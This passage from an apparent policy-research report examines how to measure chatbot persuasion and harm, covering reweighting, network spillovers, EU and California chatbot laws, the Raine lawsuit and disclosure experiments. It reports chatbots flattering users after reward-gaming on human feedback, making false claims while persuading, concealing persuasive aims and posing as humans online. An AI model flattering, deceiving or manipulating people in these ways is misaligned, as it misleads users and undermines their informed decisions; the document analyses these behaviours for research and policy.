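Chen, Kalla and Le used reweighting to estimate the effect of their missing minimum-wage ad. In the 2025 study, the ad had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. After they reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones on ten traits, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which was 3.9 points larger than the ad's before reweighting and 7.7 points larger after.

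Such a large change is surprising because the two samples differed only slightly on each trait. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, even though unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. The size of the chatbots' lead on this issue is therefore doubtful.

As with dropout, unmeasured traits such as trust in AI can still distort the result. Reweighting also can't show how a group would have reacted if no one from it took part, as when a study has no participants over 80.

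Weighting people also cannot correct for a change of model. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, the evidence instruction that had helped in the levers study raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Researchers who know how many people use each tested model can weight the models by use, but they have to run the experiment again for a model released after the study.

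### When people influence one another

Spillovers can make the population effect larger or smaller than the sum of the separate conversations. If every shift in one person's opinion causes a further shift r times as large among the people they talk to, and those people pass it on in the same way, the total is

direct effect × (1 + r + r² + …) = direct effect / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.2, a direct effect of 0.08 points becomes 0.10. With r = 0.8, it becomes 0.40.

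*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots in networks of 10 to 28 people. The 1,265 participants rated whether political statements were true, saw three responses to the same statement, and could then change their rating. In control sessions, all three responses came from other participants. In treatment sessions, one came from a bot that had the correct answer and tailored its argument to the reader. Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow, and repeated the process twice.

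On a five-point scale, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth in the treatment sessions and 0.10 in the control sessions. (The paper's summary table has these two labels reversed.) About 70% of participants with a bot followed it at least once. The researchers report that people in treatment sessions went on to follow more accurate human participants, which would be a spillover onto the network.

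The evidence for that spillover is weak because of how Proma and colleagues measured it. To make the comparison fair, they left out the most accurate account each person followed. That account was the bot for anyone who followed it, but the best human in the control sessions. Suppose a participant would follow people with errors of 1, 2 and 3. In a control session, leaving out the best gives an average error of 2.5. In a treatment session, if she follows the bot and any two of the same people, leaving out the bot gives 1.5, 2 or 2.5. Her average error is the same or lower even though she is no better at choosing which people to follow.

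Everyone in a treatment session had a bot, so the people a participant could follow had received corrections too. The experiment therefore can't show how much she learned from her own bot and how much through other people. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they seem to treat participants as independent even though people in the same session influenced each other.

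To separate direct effects from spillovers, researchers can randomize whole communities and then people within them. The hospital trial did something similar with doctors and their patients. Suppose researchers give nobody a chatbot in some towns and a random half of residents a chatbot in others, and later find the following support for a policy:

| | Support |
|---|---|
| Towns with no chatbot | 40% |
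| Towns with chatbots, people who got one | 44% |
| Towns with chatbots, people who didn't | 41% |

Support among people without a chatbot is 1 point higher if their neighbors have one, and this difference is the spillover. Researchers running an ordinary trial inside one of these towns would compare 44% with 41%, find an effect of 3 points, and predict that giving chatbots to half the town raises support by 1.5 points. Support actually rises by 2.5 points, from 40% to 42.5%.

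Community trials are expensive because people in the same town tend to be alike. If n people answer in each town and their opinions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than in a trial of separate individuals by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With 200 people per town and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so surveying 20,000 people in 100 towns is about as precise as surveying 4,000 independently sampled people. Adding towns helps much more than surveying more people in each. The communities should also have few ties to one another, which is easier to arrange with schools or workplaces than with towns whose residents talk online.

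The effects of opposing chatbots may cancel out. Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that someone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign. If one side's chatbot reaches 3% of voters, the other side's reaches 2%, and both have a lasting effect of 8.4 points, the net change is 0.08 points, compared with 0.25 if only the first side had a chatbot. The effects don't fully cancel if one side has more reach or better arguments. Researchers could test for cancellation directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot from one side, the other, both, or neither.

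Shifts in opinion don't cancel out across a population when everyone is pushed in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different friend for advice, and each friend shifts their opinion by 10 points in a random direction. The shifts mostly cancel, and average opinion typically moves by about 0.1 points. If all 10,000 instead ask one model that shifts them 10 points in the same direction, average opinion moves by 10 points. Each conversation is equally persuasive in both cases, so a trial that measured only the size of each person's shift would miss the difference.

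If nearly everyone already uses that model, researchers can't find communities without it to serve as a control group. The company that runs it could still give regions different versions for several months and survey people in each region, including those who never use chatbots.

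## Which evidence answers which policy question

A study that answers one policy question about chatbots can be nearly useless for another. For example, a legislator who wants to stop chatbots from flattering teenagers might ask whether flattery from a chatbot can change a teenager's mind, how often chatbots flatter, and whether teenagers who use them end up thinking or acting differently. She might also ask whether a chatbot was to blame in a case she has read about, and whether her bill would help.

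| Question | Methods | Estimand | Main threat | Claim the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model do this? | Vignettes, assigned conversations | Average effect of an assigned reply or conversation | Special instructions and paid participants | "This model, with these instructions, moved these people by this much" |
| How often does the behavior occur? | Conversation logs | Share of conversations that contain it | Labeling errors | "About this share of conversations contain it" |
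| Does it change people in ordinary use? | Longer trials, access trials, live-platform experiments, natural experiments | Average effect of access, or of one version over another | Low take-up, dropout, other chatbots, other events at the same time | "Offering this chatbot to these people changed this outcome by this much" |
| Did it harm this person? | Transcripts, medical history, witnesses, with population studies as background | Y(1) − Y(0) for one person | Nobody can observe Y(0) | "On this record, the chatbot probably did (or didn't) contribute" |
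| Would a given rule help? | Experiments that test the rule, staggered introduction | Average effect of the rule compared with current practice | Companies may comply differently from the tested version | "This rule, applied this way, changed this outcome by this much" |

Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that sycophantic advice leaves people more convinced they were right than critical advice does. The experiments do not establish whether a warning label would make people less sure, or whether a company forced to reduce flattery would do it well.

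### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that distort people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It has applied since February 2025, the month in which the Commission published its interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions:

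- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses one of the three kinds of technique.
- The technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behavior. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

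The ban depends on a causal effect, because a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken is one where Y(1) differs from Y(0). But the standard of proof is lower than a scientific journal's. The European Commission requires a "plausible" causal link, and regulators can act before any harm occurs if scientific knowledge and information about real-life use indicate that harm is likely. Regulators normally consider an average member of the affected group, but can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalized.

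Most persuasion experiments provide evidence on only some of these conditions. In the levers study, chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points and made some false claims, which might count as deception. But a new opinion about a rent freeze isn't a significant harm, and the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The petition experiments measured behavior, but signing an animal welfare petition isn't a significant harm either.

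The ban is harder to apply to sycophancy. It can cover manipulation that nobody intended, including techniques a model learns by gaming human feedback. The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, could be an example. But incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company has taken suitable precautions. An investigator would also need evidence that flattery led users to harmful decisions, and OpenAI's A/B test did not measure whether it did.

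Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission thinks regulators should interpret the ban narrowly.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks from their most capable models. The code covers manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company can test how persuasive a model is before releasing it, but can only guess how many people will have persuasive conversations with it.

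### Researchers' access to ChatGPT data

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the strictest level of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including risks to minors, mental well-being and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

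It is unclear how far these duties apply to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, such as most of those about a family quarrel. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled this.

The designation also gives vetted researchers the right to request data to study systemic risks or to check whether OpenAI's measures against those risks are adequate. It entitles other researchers only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which presumably excludes private conversations.

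A vetted researcher with a million conversations would still have the same problem as Sharma and colleagues, because logs don't contain Y(0), the outcome without the chatbot. Results from OpenAI's A/B tests would be more useful for estimating effects, especially if OpenAI had also surveyed the users in them, but a right to data doesn't require a company to run experiments. Vermeulen and Lemoine say AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites, but records alone won't provide the kind of randomized comparison that Agarwal and Sen made.

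### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

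From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. These counts will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 20,000 referrals one year and 30,000 the next, a larger share of its users may be in distress, or it may have more users or better detection. The reports will cover only the number of referrals and the operator's protocols, so they won't include the number of users, which is needed to calculate a rate. Even a correct rate would show only how often people express suicidal thoughts to chatbots, not whether chatbots cause or prevent those thoughts.

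A second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), will replace the provisions on minors, including the three-hour reminder. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties start in July. Operators will have to determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. Eichen and Leong write that operators who allow children to use their chatbots must also assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it, undergo independent audits, and turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default.

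There is little direct evidence on whether turning off memory protects children. Akbulut and colleagues detected no effect of memory on how close participants felt to a chatbot, but their trial lasted five days, and the law concerns children who may use a chatbot for years.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills Newsom signed that day also include limits on chatbot sessions. The finding that heavier ChatGPT users were lonelier is weak support for these limits, because those people chose how long to use it. Zhao and colleagues' trial is better evidence, but it tested two weeks without AI, not a limit on how long a teenager can chat at one time.

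### Why an average can't settle one person's case

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to ThePrint, they allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming everyone else.

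In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit. Negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

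Even a perfect trial couldn't settle whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. Suppose a very large trial finds that some harm happens to 10 in 100,000 people without a chatbot and 12 in 100,000 with one. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot caused 2 of the 12 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is 1 in 6. That is correct only if the chatbot never prevents the harm. The same averages fit very different possibilities:

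| Cases per 100,000 people | Without chatbot | Prevented by chatbot | Caused by chatbot | With chatbot | Share of cases among users that the chatbot caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents none | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| It prevents half | 10 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 58% |
| It prevents all | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 100% |

If p₁ is the rate of harm with the chatbot and p₀ the rate without it, a trial shows only that the chatbot caused at least (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the cases among its users. If the two rates are equal, this minimum is zero, but the chatbot could still have caused five cases and prevented five others. A company therefore can't clear itself in an individual case by showing that its chatbot does no harm on average.

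Plaintiffs in American civil cases generally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. If a chatbot more than doubled the rate of a harm, it would have caused more than half of the cases among its users. But a court knows much more about Adam Raine than that he used ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but people already at risk may also be the ones a chatbot can harm most. The 100 referrals and the replies his parents complain about only show what ChatGPT wrote. To judge their effect, a court would have to consider evidence such as what he planned before and after particular conversations, and whether he stopped seeking help elsewhere.

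The right comparison also depends on the legal claim. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. For a design claim, the natural comparison is between what happened and what would have happened with a safer version of ChatGPT, rather than with no chatbot. For a failure-to-warn claim, it is between what happened and what would have happened if the same ChatGPT had come with an adequate warning.

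### Experiments that test the rule itself

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and randomly varied what participants learned about it. One group got no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive aim.

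| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

In the researchers' statistical model, the AI label changed the shift by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. They had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 3.7 points as negligible. The whole interval falls within that limit, a test that Luettgau and colleagues' comparison of chatbots and search engines didn't meet. The limit is generous, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's effect, but the interval makes it unlikely that the label reduced the shift by more than about 2 points.

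The label probably failed because, even without it, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. The result therefore doesn't apply to settings like r/ChangeMyView, where the Zurich team's accounts posed as people and a label would have revealed that an AI wrote their comments.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved its effect, but the experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered because participants learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim all at once. The instruction to conceal may be the most alarming part, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose.

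Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that can be given without knowing a chatbot's instructions. It told people that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot then tried to change participants' views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take.

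In the first experiment, the warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points. In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points (interval −0.04 to 6.51) and the specific one by 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93). The two warnings didn't differ significantly, but with intervals this wide, one could still be quite a bit better than the other.

Orchinik and Rand report that a warning reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%, but this figure depends on how they combined the results. They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then averaged the percentages. When they instead averaged the reductions in points, they got 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average shift without a warning. The two methods can give different answers because the chatbot changed opinions much more on some topics than on others. The warning clearly helped people resist,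 but it is less certain that it halved persuasion.

Regression to the mean could bias the percentages in the other direction. The chatbot argued against the starting position of everyone who wasn't near the middle of the scale, so some of the 8.42-point change may have happened without persuasion. If that accounted for 2 points, the chatbot's real effect would be 6.42 points, and the 2.06-point reduction would be 32% of that effect instead of 24%. The comparison in points between people with and without a warning is still sound.

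### Would the warnings work outside a survey?

Participants in both studies read a disclosure or warning and then immediately had to talk to a persuasive chatbot. In ordinary use, someone might see the same banner every day for a year and stop noticing it, or a political question might come up months after they last read the warning. Neither study measured opinions again later, so it is also unknown whether warned participants still differed from the others after a month.

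A disclosure could also work better outside a survey, where people could refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot once they knew its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, so their estimate leaves out anyone who would have closed the window immediately. After those two rounds, people who knew the chatbot's intent wrote slightly more messages than the control group, perhaps because they wanted to argue.

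Demand effects could make the warnings look more protective than they are, because people who have just read that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may not want to admit that it succeeded.

A smaller shift in belief isn't always an improvement. A warning that makes people resist a chatbot's false claims might also make them resist a chatbot that corrects a false conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they didn't test the warning on chatbots that debunk false beliefs. A better measure than the size of the shift would be whether warned people reject false claims and still accept true ones.

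A company or government that wants to slant a chatbot secretly won't disclose its intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audits. A general warning partly avoids this problem because a regulator could require it on every chatbot, slanted or not.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Lawmakers often have to decide before anyone has tested a rule properly. Suppose a rule would cost $20 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm a year if chatbots cause that harm, but nothing if they don't. If lawmakers think there is a 30% chance that the harm is real, the rule's expected benefit is 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million a year. That is $10 million more than the cost, so waiting for proof loses $10 million a year on average.

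This calculation depends on the $100 million estimate, and early estimates of an effect are often too large. Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 0.1 SD, and many teams test it with 200 people per group. In a study that small, an estimate has to reach about 0.2 SD to be statistically significant, so only about one in six teams will get a significant result. Those significant estimates will average about 0.25 SD. If only those teams publish, lawmakers will read about an effect two and a half times its true size. Correcting for an overestimate of that size would lower the rule's expected benefit from $30 million to $12 million, which is less than the rule costs.

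The drawbacks of a rule are uncertain too, and they aren't all financial. Under Adam's Law, many operators will have to check users' ages. California's attorney general has proposed regulations that would let them do this with facial analysis or government identification, which some people won't want to give to a chatbot company. A July 2026 analysis of the bill for the California Assembly records the American Innovators Network's objection that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. A rule that makes chatbots less willing to discuss distress could also harm people who have nobody else to talk to.

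Lawmakers who wait for proof of a rare and irreversible harm may wait indefinitely, because a trial would need so many people. It would also be wrong to let the harm continue just to count it. A cheap rule that lawmakers can easily reverse, such as a warning, needs less evidence than a ban.

Lawmakers can still estimate the value of good evidence. A one-year trial that settled whether the harm in the first example was real would let them adopt the rule only if it was. Their expected gain would then be 0.3 × (100 − 20) = $24 million a year, compared with $10 million from adopting the rule without the trial. Waiting for the trial would forgo $10 million in expected gains once but add $14 million in every later year. Lawmakers would do better still to apply the rule to some people immediately and measure its effect on them.

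### Introducing a rule in stages

In a staggered introduction, groups get a new rule or feature at different times, ideally in random order, until everyone has it. The groups still waiting show what would have happened without it. Each group has a planned starting date, unlike a company's holdout group.

Suppose a company plans to turn off memory by default for all its teenage users. It randomly divides their accounts into three groups and makes the change for one group in March, one in April and one in May. Each month it asks the teenagers whether they have talked to another person about a personal problem. The table shows the percentage who say yes, in bold for months when memory is off.

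| Group | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in March | 30% | **34%** | **35%** | **36%** |
| Starts in April | 30% | 31% | **35%** | **36%** |
| Starts in May | 30% | 31% | 32% | **36%** |

From February to May, the percentage rises by 6 points in every group. It rises by 1 point a month even in groups still waiting for the new setting, perhaps because of something happening at school. A company that had switched everyone in March might have credited the whole 6 points to the setting. In March, the first group is at 34% and the others are at 31%, so the effect is 3 points. In April, the figures are 35% and 32%, which again gives 3 points.

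The rollout order should be random because volunteers would bias the comparison. If the most safety-minded companies adopted a rule first, their users might already have been doing better or improving faster. Because a few companies have most of the users, randomizing accounts within each company gives far more precise estimates than randomizing whole companies. Where friends are likely to influence one another, researchers could randomize whole schools instead.

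Most laws start for everyone on the same day, as Article 50 of the AI Act did. Researchers can compare places with and without a law, but a company may change its product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, and other places may pass similar laws. The DSA's new duties will apply to ChatGPT in January 2027 but not to chatbots the Commission hasn't designated. Researchers can compare these too, but ChatGPT was designated because of its size, and its users' outcomes may have been changing differently from those of people who use smaller chatbots.

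When a law sets a deadline, operators can introduce the required changes in stages before it. Most of the duties in Adam's Law begin on July 1, 2027, and an operator could turn off memory for randomly chosen groups of minors starting in January. A legislature could also require large operators to phase in a feature in random order and publish the results. It should be reluctant to do so for a protection that is likely to save lives, unless operators can't provide it to everyone at once.

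A staggered introduction measures short-term effects best, because no group is left for comparison once the last one has started, which in the example happens in May. The company could use the March group as the control for the May group only if the effect on the March group had stopped changing. If that effect grew by 2 points between April and May while the May group gained its first 3 points, the comparison would give an effect of only 1 point. Researchers who expect an effect to build up slowly should leave longer gaps between the groups, so that the effect on the first group has time to develop while the last is still waiting.
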